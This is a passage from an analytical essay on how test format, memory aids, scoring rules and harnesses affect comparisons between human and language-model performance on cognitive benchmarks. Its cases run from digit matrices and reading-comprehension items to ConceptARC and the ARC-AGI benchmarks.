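This is a reasonable defence, and it has the same form as the argument that people score badly without a pencil. But the experiment changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. Without code, GPT-4 was told to give only the answer. With code, it usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning, and the researchers repeated a problem whenever it gave no definite answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning.

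Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then altered the digit matrices. In one version they moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols. Three hundred people recruited online each answered ten problems of one kind.

| Who took the test | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
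|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.715 | 0.771 | 0.704 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.813 | 0.480 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.477 | 0.792 |

On the original matrices, both models beat people by about ten percentage points. With the blank in another cell, they trailed by almost thirty. GPT-4 could find the blank, naming its position correctly in all nine checks. The problem also doesn't obviously require counting, so the earlier reply doesn't apply to this result. A likely reason is that when the blank is at the end, the answer is simply the next piece of text, which suits a language model. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to use cells that come after it. People see the whole grid, and find the two forms about equally easy. This seemingly harmless change of format handicapped the models, just as switching from pictures to text can handicap people.

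The human baseline also differed between the studies. Lewis and Mitchell paid their participants and used attention checks. Their participants did better on the original matrices than the UCLA students, who had taken part for course credit. GPT-4 still outscored the paid participants on that version, but by less than it would have outscored the students.

These models are now several generations old, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained for reasoning. The 2025 models in NeuroCognition took text matrices with more complicated rules and the blank always in the same corner, so their scores do not show whether newer models have overcome the weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found. Together, the two studies show how much the difficulty of text matrices can vary for people, who averaged 0.715 on digits and 0.444 on letter strings when they wrote their own answers.

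### Searching boxes with and without a record

NeuroCognition's spatial working memory test gives clearer evidence about the effect of format, because the task is the same in text and in pictures. A computer hides a token in one of several boxes, and the solver opens boxes one at a time until they find it. The computer then hides the token again in a box that has not held it before, and this repeats until every box has held it. The easy version has eight boxes and one token. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, and the solver must find each kind 12 times.

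In the text version, the boxes have numbers and the feedback is in words. In the picture version, they appear on a grid and the solver answers with coordinates. There is also a version that combines the picture with text. The score is

(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

A guess counts as an error if it could not have succeeded, because the box was empty a moment ago, has already yielded every token it can, or does not exist. Unlucky guesses that could have succeeded do not lower the score. Somebody who finds all 24 tokens in 80 guesses, eight of them errors, scores 24/24 × (1 − 8/80) = 0.90.

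In the clinical test, people must remember which boxes they have opened. A language model keeps nothing between turns except the text in its prompt, so Haznitrama and colleagues always gave the models a full history of moves and results. The 11 volunteers searched once without a record, as in the clinical test, and once with the same history as the models. They could not take notes in either condition.

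| Who took the test | Text, easy | Text, hard | Pictures, easy | Pictures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no history | 0.929 | 0.838 | 0.957 | 0.891 |
| People, with history | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.631 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.793 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.630 | 0.005 |

On hard text items, people score 0.162 below GPT-5 when they have no record of their earlier moves. When they can see those moves, the gap shrinks by about four fifths, to 0.030. Claude Sonnet 4, which is unchanged, goes from slightly ahead of people to well behind them.

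The comparison varies memory load and the presence of a picture independently, so their effects can be separated. In the hard text condition, where people read about numbered boxes and had nothing to look at, a written history raised the human score by 0.132. The history would have helped little if people had done badly because they could not see the boxes. (Letting people reread a statement, as in the next section's experiment, relieves memory in a similar way.) Without a history, people did only slightly better with pictures than with text, and the effect of modality was not significant (p = .119).

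With 11 people, that result cannot rule out a modest benefit from pictures. When people had no record of the history, they scored slightly higher with pictures at both levels. A picture may make it easier to remember where one has been, and on hard items the advantage disappeared once people had the history. Some participants, however, numbered the boxes in the picture because they found numbers easier to remember than positions.

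Haznitrama and colleagues do not state whether people searched with or without the history first. If they searched without it first, practice would account for some of their improvement, especially as they did three runs of each version without the history and only one with it. The significance test was also meant for separate groups, although the same people took part in both conditions. Still, practice is unlikely to be the main cause, because everyone found the search much easier with the history and blamed their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened.

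The scoring rule is another reason to expect a large effect, because a careful reader of the history would avoid almost every error it counts. Providing the history changes the test from mostly measuring whether people remember their moves to mostly measuring whether they check the list. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that the versions for people and models are not fully equivalent, and describe the remaining demand as manipulating information rather than storing it. That description is fair, but it means that a perfect score from a model with the full record is not evidence that its working memory is better than a person's. The text version also need not be spatial, since a solver can treat the boxes as items on a numbered list.

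The models seem to struggle with pictures partly because they have trouble locating the boxes. On hard picture items, more than half of Claude's 144 guesses named a position with no box in it. None of the ten models did this in the text version. When GPT-5 received text as well as the hard picture, its score rose from 0.631 to 0.989. People worked with the same grid and coordinates, so this is a weakness of the models' vision rather than an unavoidable result of the picture format.

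### Sorting cards by a hidden rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well somebody adapts when a rule changes without warning. The solver matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each choice was right. For example, a card with two red triangles matches one red circle by colour, but two green triangles by both number and shape. The rule changes after five correct choices in a row. The hard version adds background colour as another possible rule.

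Each completed rule earns

5 / (number of choices made under that rule)

and the final score is the average over all the rules, with zero for any that the solver does not complete. Because nobody announces a change, the solver will usually make at least one mistake before noticing it. One mistake and five correct choices give 5/6, or about 0.83. A score of 0.8 is therefore close to the practical ceiling and doesn't mean that the solver failed a fifth of the test.

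On easy text items, people averaged 0.815 when they relied on memory and 0.859 when they had the same history as GPT-5, which scored 0.848. On hard text items, the corresponding scores were 0.792, 0.825 and 0.815. These differences are small compared with the spread between individuals, so the sensible conclusion is that people and GPT-5 are about equally good. But a leaderboard that listed only one of the human scores would rank GPT-5 above people if it used the score without a history, and below them if it used the score with one.

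The history helped people by an average of 0.056 across all the card versions, compared with 0.082 in the box search. That fits the difference between the tasks. A list of earlier moves shows directly which boxes are empty, but the solver still has to infer the current sorting rule from the pattern of right and wrong choices.

Text did not make the task easy for every model. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.230 on the easy text version, well below its 0.420 with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues also report two error rates that show what went wrong. On turns where feedback had already excluded at least one rule, Qwen returned to an excluded rule 73% of the time. After it got three choices in a row right, suggesting it had found the rule, 77% of its choices were wrong. Qwen made these errors even though it had the entire record in its prompt.

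Haznitrama and colleagues also tested whether the same conditions are difficult for people and models. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty rankings close to people's, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79, about as high as the typical correlation between two people. They see this as a sign of human-like cognition. Their reported p-values are consistent with a ranking of ten conditions, the number in box search and card sorting combined. If the ranking did combine the two tests, some of the agreement comes from the scoring formulas, because a solver who makes almost no avoidable mistakes scores close to 1 on box search but only about 0.8 on card sorting.

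## Short statements read once or reread

The box search and the card game run over many turns, so people understandably do better with a written record. Memory can also matter when a text is only a few sentences long, and two studies of reading comprehension give an idea of how much. They serve as a control case because their task was already verbal, so no picture or sound is lost in converting it to words. The main change is whether people can still see the text when they answer.

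In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) wanted to test models on language so simple that its difficulty could not explain wrong answers. They wrote 40 items using common verbs and ordinary names. One item reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, which she did. The longer items involve five people. In one, Alice kissed Jessica and Mary, Samuel kissed Jessica, and Mary kissed Andrew, and the reader has to say whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is yes for half the items and no for the rest.

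Four hundred native English speakers on Prolific each answered 20 of the 40 questions three times, with the statement and the question on the same screen. Seven models from 2023 and early 2024 answered all 40 questions three times with no limit on length, and three times when prompted to answer in a single word.

People got about 90% right, and 51 of the 400 made no mistakes. The models as a group did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, averaging 83%. Falcon-180B-Chat and Meta's Llama 2 both averaged 66%, while Google's Bard scored below chance. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

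### The same statements without a second look

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* (2026), Rakshit, Hu and colleagues gave the same items to 120 new participants in a preregistered study. Half saw the statement and question together, as in the original study. The other half saw the statement first, then the question, and could not go back to the statement.

| Who took the test | Correct answers |
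|---|---|
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |
| People, statement still visible | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| People, statement gone | 73.0% |

Taking the statement away nearly doubled the human error rate, from 14.8% to 27%. People who could look back at it scored above the two older models, GPT-4 and Falcon, while those who could not scored below both. The answers from these two models came from the original study. Rakshit and colleagues ran the OpenAI reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 in December 2025, and both scored above people in either condition.

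The reversal does occur in these data, but the gaps are small. With 40 items, each item counts for 2.5 percentage points, so Falcon led the people who read without looking back by about one item, and GPT-4 led them by about three. When people could look back, they led GPT-4 by less than two items. Falcon's 76% also seems to cover only its one-word answers. Its average over both settings, 66%, would put it behind people in either condition. The evidence for a difference between the two groups of people is much stronger, since a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the display made no difference.

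A smaller puzzle is why people who could look back scored 85.2% this time and about 90% in the original study. Rakshit and colleagues put the difference down to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they believe the original average included. Dentella and colleagues write that they left these checks out of the analysis. Even if they didn't, the checks would explain little. They made up 5% of the trials, so if everybody passed them, the score on the other 95% would have been

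(0.90 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.895

which is only half a point lower. Repetition is another candidate, because the original participants saw every question three times and the new ones saw no repeats. Participants from the same website can also simply differ from one study to the next.

### Which display is fair

Rakshit and colleagues argue that the version without rereading is closer to ordinary comprehension. In conversation, words are gone once spoken, and readers tend to go back only when they have failed to understand something. According to the paper, showing the statement and question on the screen together turns comprehension into problem-solving, because people can read the question first and then scan the statement for the relevant name.

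This seems right as a description of conversation. But a language model answering a question can access the entire prompt throughout, which is more like having the page in front of you. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge this and call the choice of comparison "an interesting question". They still prefer the condition without rereading, partly because some models' predictions correlate with how long people take to read each word when they cannot look back. That correlation is evidence about predicting the next word, and it doesn't show that a model answering a question about a finished statement has anything like a human reader's memory limits.

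Whether people should be able to reread a statement depends on what researchers want to show. To measure how much people take in from speech, researchers should let them hear it once. But to show that a model understands a written statement better than a person does, they should let the person keep the statement in view while answering. Otherwise, some of the model's lead comes from having the text when the person doesn't.

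However, neither condition exactly matches the model's situation. Language models of this kind process a prompt in order, so the model reads the statement before the question but can refer back to the statement while it answers. The closest human equivalent would be to show the statement alone and then add the question underneath. People who saw everything at once also had the advantage of knowing what to look for before they started reading. Part of the 12-point difference may come from losing that advantage, and the rest from forgetting. Testing a group that read the question first and then saw the statement only once would help separate the two effects.

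Dentella and her co-authors do not appear to have replied to the objection about rereading, but two of them have since kept the text on screen in another experiment. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 313 people with 25 models on conditional sentences in four languages. Each text stayed visible while the person typed an answer, though nobody could return to an earlier question. This matches the models' access to the text more closely, but the paper does not discuss the effect of this choice, so it does little to answer the objection.

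### Plausible inferences that count as mistakes

People still make some errors when they have the text in view. Four in ten of the original questions are about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do in return. In one item, Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, and the question is whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, so a reader who assumes that Donna kissed her back is marked wrong. Dentella and colleagues concede that some people will understand the verb this way.

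Participants did worse on questions about a reciprocal action whether or not they could reread the statement. The coefficients were −1.67 with the statement in view and −1.0 without it, so the penalty was no smaller for those who could reread. If these are log-odds, such questions cut the odds of the expected answer by about 81% and 63% respectively. By rereading, participants could check who had kissed whom, but they could not find out whether to assume a kiss in return.

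Bard and Gemini, the weakest of the older models, had the same difficulty. Rakshit and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models are both sensitive to what a text implies. The pattern fits that explanation, but a model could also produce the same pattern by relying on common word associations, without working out what the people in the story would do.

The answer key has a further problem, because the text about Steve, Molly and Donna does not strictly settle whether anybody kissed Molly. To answer no, the reader has to infer that the statement mentions every relevant kiss, which is an ordinary assumption. In a similar item, a Mistral model replied that the text did not give enough information to tell whether Molly hugged John. The original coding marked this as wrong. Readers are therefore expected to make one everyday inference, that the statement is complete, but are marked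 wrong for making another, that a kiss is returned.

The study of conditional sentences, by contrast, counts such inferences as correct. In one item, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary had promised Paul €50 if he mowed it. The question is whether, going by what Mary said, Paul got the money. In formal logic, he could still have got €50 for some other reason. But most listeners take the promise to mean "only if", and Morosi and colleagues count "no" as correct. They found that people regularly drew such inferences, while some models followed the logical rule exactly and missed them. People therefore gained marks in the lawn items for assuming what a speaker usually means, although they had lost marks in the kissing items for assuming what usually happens. A model that interprets sentences literally could score above or below people, depending on which inferences the answer key counts as correct.

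### Log probabilities and long answers

Rakshit and colleagues also scored Llama 2 without asking it to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can give it the statement and question and compare the probabilities of the two answers. The score for an item is

log P(expected answer | text) − log P(other answer | text)

and the model counts as correct if this is above zero. By this measure, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got every item right, compared with its average of 66% in the original study. A general preference for "yes" cannot explain the result, because the expected answer was "no" to half the questions. The difference between the two probabilities was smaller for kissing, hugging and greeting, which suggests that these items made the model less certain too.

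Some of the improvement may have come from other changes in the procedure. The original answers seem to come from continuing conversations, where repeating a question could imply that the earlier answer was wrong. The new test presented each item without worked examples or earlier exchanges.

The probability score also gives the model an advantage over people. A model that rates "yes" at 51% and "no" at 49% gets full credit if "yes" is correct, even though it might well produce the wrong word in use, while people got credit only for the answer they gave. In an earlier dispute over judgements of grammar, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models overestimates what AI can do. The objection also applies here if the aim is to rank a model against people. It is weaker if the aim is to find out whether the model has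 picked up the information at all, since two models with the same written answers may differ in this.

A later paper from the same group, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025), criticises the use of probabilities on other grounds. It measured the probabilities eight models assigned to different kinds of odd sentence. The models assigned even lower probabilities to absurd but grammatical phrases, such as "a glass of cold laptops", than to phrases in the wrong order, such as "a glass of water cold". A low probability therefore does not show what is wrong with a sentence. This is a serious problem for tests of grammar, but a smaller one for the kissing items, where only the final "yes" or "no" differs.

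The models' long answers raised a different scoring problem. People always replied in one word, even when they were free to write more, so their answers were easy to mark. The models often wrote paragraphs, which someone had to interpret. Dentella and colleagues say they gave the models the benefit of the doubt, but they marked Falcon wrong for replying that yes, Andrew was laughed at, when the expected answer was yes.

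Rakshit and colleagues recruited 350 people to judge all 840 long answers, with at least five judges for each statement and question. They overturned a verdict if 80% or more of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 verdicts in the models' favour and 54 against them, a net gain of 137 answers, or about 16 percentage points. With so few judges, some of these reversals are probably noise. Five people tossing coins would agree by at least four to one on three eighths of the answers. But noise alone would be unlikely to favour the models by more than three to one.

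The judges agreed with the original coding by the same 80% margin on only 32.7% of the answers. They reversed it on another 29%, which leaves about 38% with no clear verdict. To mark the answers, the judges had to understand the same awkward statements, and people in the comprehension test had missed 15% of those even with the text in view. The judges' majority view is a useful check on the original coding but not a reliable answer key.

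### Longer descriptions

These results mean that some of the human deficit on a text-only version of a perceptual task may come from how the text is displayed. If people lose 12 points on a few sentences about who kissed whom, they could lose more on a paragraph about a room with 20 objects. The size of that loss is a guess because a room, unlike a list of unrelated kisses, has a structure that readers can picture. But if a researcher removes the picture and also hides the description before asking the question, readers cannot tell from the score alone how much of the loss comes from each change.

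In McCarty and Morales's imagery experiment, people could replay the spoken instructions but could not look back and forth between written steps. Testing a written version that stayed on the screen would show whether this affected their performance.

People may still score below the strongest models when the text stays visible. In this experiment, they scored almost 15 points below o1-mini and GPT-5 on material with no visual content. They still had to search a sequence of names for the relevant pair, as Larkin and Simon described, and they had no diagram with arrows from each person to the next.

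## Grid puzzles shown to people as pictures and to models as numbers

Unlike the kissing items, ARC puzzles have pictures. In nearly all published comparisons, people see the pictures while the models get rows of digits. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. Chollet wanted to test reasoning without relying on language or schooling, so the rules use ideas he considered close to innate, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry.

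A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. According to *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), the puzzle files store the colours as digits, which the web interface displays as colours. The key printed in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) starts with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. Here is one small grid in both forms:

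| Picture | Digits |
|---|---|
| ⬛🟦🟦⬛⬛ | 0 1 1 0 0 |
| ⬛🟦🟦⬛⬛ | 0 1 1 0 0 |
| ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛ | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| ⬛⬛🟨🟨⬛ | 0 0 4 4 0 |
| ⬛⬛🟨🟨⬛ | 0 0 4 4 0 |

Suppose the input grid has a blue square above a yellow one, and only the blue square is left in the output. Most people would say the rule is to remove the lower square. If the colours are written as digits and yellow has the higher digit, a solver could also conclude that the rule is to remove the square with the higher number. That rule fits this pair just as well, but it gives the wrong answer if the next grid has yellow above blue. Someone looking at the colours would not think of it, because colours have no numerical order.

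The two forms therefore don't contain quite the same information. The digits contain everything in the picture, plus a numerical order. The forms also differ in how easy they are to use, since two cells that touch vertically in the picture are five entries apart in this text, and 30 apart in the widest grids.

### ConceptARC as digits and as pictures

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced simpler puzzles organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 tasks. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on these tasks, once with the grids as digits and once as pictures. The human results used for comparison were unpublished data from the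 2023 study, in which people recruited through Prolific worked from pictures. The scores count one attempt per task.

| Who took the test | Digits | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | no data | 73.0% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| o3, medium effort, with Python | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |

o3's lead over people is small. Sampling error on 480 tasks is about ±3.8 percentage points, and probably more, because the tasks come in threes that share a rule. The lead also depends on the effort setting, as it did in the umbrella experiment. At low effort, o3 scored 68.3% on the digits, below the human average.

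The drop in the models' scores from digits to pictures is far too large to be chance. The models often misjudged how many rows and columns a grid had. When they could run Python, they used image-processing software to compensate. Access to Python raised o3's score on the pictures by more than 20 points but did not improve its score on the digits.

People and models also answered in different ways. The models had to write out the whole grid as digits, even when they were shown a picture, so they could misread a colour or give it the wrong number. People filled in the grid in an editor with a Copy button, presumably for copying the input. This would help most with the "clean up" tasks, where the answer is the original grid minus some stray cells or shapes. People got 89% of these right, while o3 got 46.7% with digits and Python. In the "count" tasks, where the answer is often a single short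 row or column, o3 got 80% and people got 61%. Beger and colleagues conclude that models have trouble producing complex grids. People might also make more mistakes if they had to type several hundred digits.

The scoring rule also matters. Claude sometimes gave the right grid in the wrong format, for example with brackets around the rows. Accepting such answers would raise its score on the digits from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost the same as the human score, but would not change the score of o3 at medium effort.

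### The rules behind the answers

A correct grid does not show which rule the solver used, such as removing the lower square or removing the one with the higher number. The models therefore also had to state their rule in words, as people had done in 2023 for the tasks they solved. Beger and colleagues classed a rule as intended if it captured the idea the designers had in mind, unintended if it fit all the example pairs in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit them.

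In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and a participant wrote just that. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes each shape's colour, and removing the first two. The people in the study never saw those numbers. Gemini's rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid for the test.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude happened to get it right with a different rule: find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gives the middle number in a row such as 2 5 8, but not in 5 2 8.

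The next table shows the rules behind the correct grids only. The models had digits, medium effort and Python.

| Who took the test | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. However, nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too vague to classify. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the human figure would be 26%. That is unlikely, since 91% of the classifiable human rules were intended, but the true difference may be smaller than the reported gap of about 20 percentage points.

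Multiplying accuracy by the share of intended rules gives the proportion of all tasks that a solver got right for the intended reason. In the run where o3 scored 77.1%, 68.4% of its correct grids had an intended rule:

o3: 0.771 × 0.684 ≈ 0.53

People: 0.730 × 0.740 ≈ 0.54

The human figure rises to about 0.68 if all the unclassified rules were intended. By this measure, o3's four-point lead disappears, although its run with Python reaches 0.55, matching the lowest human estimate. This is what Beger and colleagues mean when they write that accuracy on text can overestimate a model's competence.

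Beger and colleagues accept that a rule that fits every example is not a mistake, however odd it looks to a person. But unintended rules produce correct grids less often. Based on the percentages for o3's run with digits and Python, about 96% of its intended rules led to a correct grid, compared with about 55% of its unintended ones. Nearly half of the shortcuts therefore already lower the accuracy score, while the rest still count as correct.

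With pictures, by contrast, scoring only the final grid understates how often the models find the intended rule. o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. These models often stated the right rule but put an object in the wrong place or drew a grid of the wrong size. When the grids changed from digits to pictures, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but its rate of intended rules fell by only about 17, from 57% to 40%. Most of its trouble with pictures therefore seems to come from reading or drawing the grid.

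Classifying the rules takes judgement. Four members of the team independently classified 192 of them, and pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The models' rules also varied from run to run. On 48 tasks that each model attempted three times, only about 55% of the rules fell into the same class every time, although the totals hardly changed. Gemini's sorting by colour number is therefore an example of what models sometimes do.

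The model might also have made up its stated rule after finding the answer. The rule matched the model's own grid in more than 90% of the cases examined, but that does not prove that the model used the rule to find the answer. The human score may understate competence too, since some people may have seen the intended rule and then coloured a cell wrongly. Nobody can tell how many did, because the 2023 study collected no rules for the tasks people failed.

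The models may also have seen these puzzles in training, because ConceptARC has been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and tested openly available models on 1,600 of them, all presented as digits. Each puzzle had ten test grids instead of three. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right but solved all ten for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Many test grids are a good way to catch shortcuts without interpreting anybody's rules, since a shortcut that works on one grid will often fail on another. But a single careless mistake also counts as failing the puzzle, and there is no human score to show how often people would get all ten right.

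### The missing condition

The empty cell in the ConceptARC table, for people given the grids as digits, matters most for the human baseline. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) points out that it might be unfair to compare people who see pictures with models that get text, and it reports a test of a model on pictures. Beger and colleagues write that giving people the digits "has not been tested", and there does not seem to be a published experiment that has done it since.

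People would probably score below 73.0% on the digits, but it is hard to guess by how much. In the study by Webb and colleagues, students made about as many errors on digit matrices as other people had made on the original picture test. But those matrices had only nine cells with a few digits in each, and an ARC grid can have 900. People with coloured pencils and the key could turn the digits back into a picture, which would be slow but would remove most of the difficulty.

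The missing condition also affects the comparison of rules. Beger and colleagues counted the words in these rules and found that people wrote more about objects, such as shapes and lines, while models wrote more about cells, rows and values. They take this as further evidence that models rely less on the intended abstractions. But the models worked with digits and the people with pictures, and a person given a table of numbers will naturally write about rows and values too. The difference in word counts could therefore come from the format, the solver or both.

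The results for o3 suggest that the format affects which rules it states. At medium effort, about 34% of the valid rules it stated were unintended when it had digits and 16% when it had pictures, counting rules stated with both correct and incorrect grids. The share was 32% when it had pictures and Python, which can turn a picture back into numbers. Part of the difference may arise because o3 found valid rules for fewer of the picture tasks, perhaps those with the most obvious rules. Still, if digits lead o3 towards shortcuts, they might also lead people towards them.

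Beger and colleagues reply that they are mainly disputing the belief that a high score on the digits proves humanlike abstraction. Their argument against that belief holds however people would do with the digits, because it depends only on the models' rules. Their further claim, that models capture the intended ideas much less often than people do, is less secure until people and models have been tested in the same format.

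In a small additional experiment to test how much models depend on digits, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as ! for 0 and ? for 1, and gave the public ARC puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Over two runs, its average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original benchmark and from 23% to 15% on its successor. They suspect that the model's training data included ARC puzzles in the usual notation. The model may also process digits better than strings of punctuation. GPT-4's score had hardly changed, however, when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in their matrices with symbols.

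Other evidence also suggests that models have had practice with ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of the foundation's puzzles, which refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour key. Models may therefore be familiar with the digits in a way that untrained people are not, and a fair test of people on the text version would need to include some practice items.

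### Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, and two successors. The best-known human baseline for ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC* (2024), which gave five puzzles each to 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. With three attempts per puzzle, they solved on average 76.2% of the training set and 64.2% of the harder evaluation set. Across both sets, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The same data can therefore support the claim that people solve about two thirds of the evaluation set or that they can solve nearly all of it.

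In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. Both scores are above the human score of 64.2%, but they come from a different set of 100 unpublished puzzles. Beger and colleagues describe the set that people took as somewhat easier. People also had three attempts, while ARC Prize normally allows two. Easier puzzles and an extra attempt would both help people, so neither explains o3's lead. The difference in format might, because people saw colours while o3 received digits, which suit it better.

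ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. A human score of 100% means that the group together could solve every puzzle, even if no individual came close to that score, so comparing a model's accuracy with it would be a mistake.

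Under ARC Prize's testing policy, models on both benchmarks receive the puzzle, return a grid, and by default have no tools such as Python. People use an interface with some helper functions for building the answer. ARC Prize describes these as conveniences that give no information advantage. That is correct, but the "clean up" tasks suggest that help with building the answer can matter even when it reveals nothing about the rule.

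### ARC-AGI-3

The third benchmark, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has a few keys to press or, in some games, cells to click. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

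(human actions / model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and credit for beating the human baseline is capped.

Members of the public played the games in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game once, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

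On this basis, ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. The rows of its table for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42%, finished the game. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The human baseline for each level is the median among people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. A typical person would therefore score well below 100% on this scale, and a model that reaches 100% has matched the successful players on every level.

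When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context window. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result without the adapter. At maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

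OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in July, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was misleading because the lower score came from the Standard harness.

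In the box search, a record of earlier moves brought people close to a perfect score. Here a better memory does the same for a model. The adapter seems the more natural choice for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness fairer for comparing models with one another. Neither harness matches the human conditions exactly, because the model can keep exact written notes of coordinates and rules in both, while the players in San Francisco had no scratch pad.

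ARC Prize writes that "Humans and AI received identical information". Both got the same short prompt and list of available actions, and neither was told that the game came from ARC Prize. But the same information can be easier to use in one format than in another. People looked at a coloured screen and clicked on cells, while models had to give a cell's coordinates as two numbers from 0 to 63. The testing policy does not specify whether models receive each frame as numbers, as an image or as both.

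It is unclear how much the format of the frames matters. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that it is not what holds models back. In a version of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, so the model could evidently handle the frames. But the harness let the model run Python code on its record of the game, and may have helped by putting the frames into a more usable format. In another game, Opus scored 0.0% with and without the harness, so the format cannot be the only obstacle.

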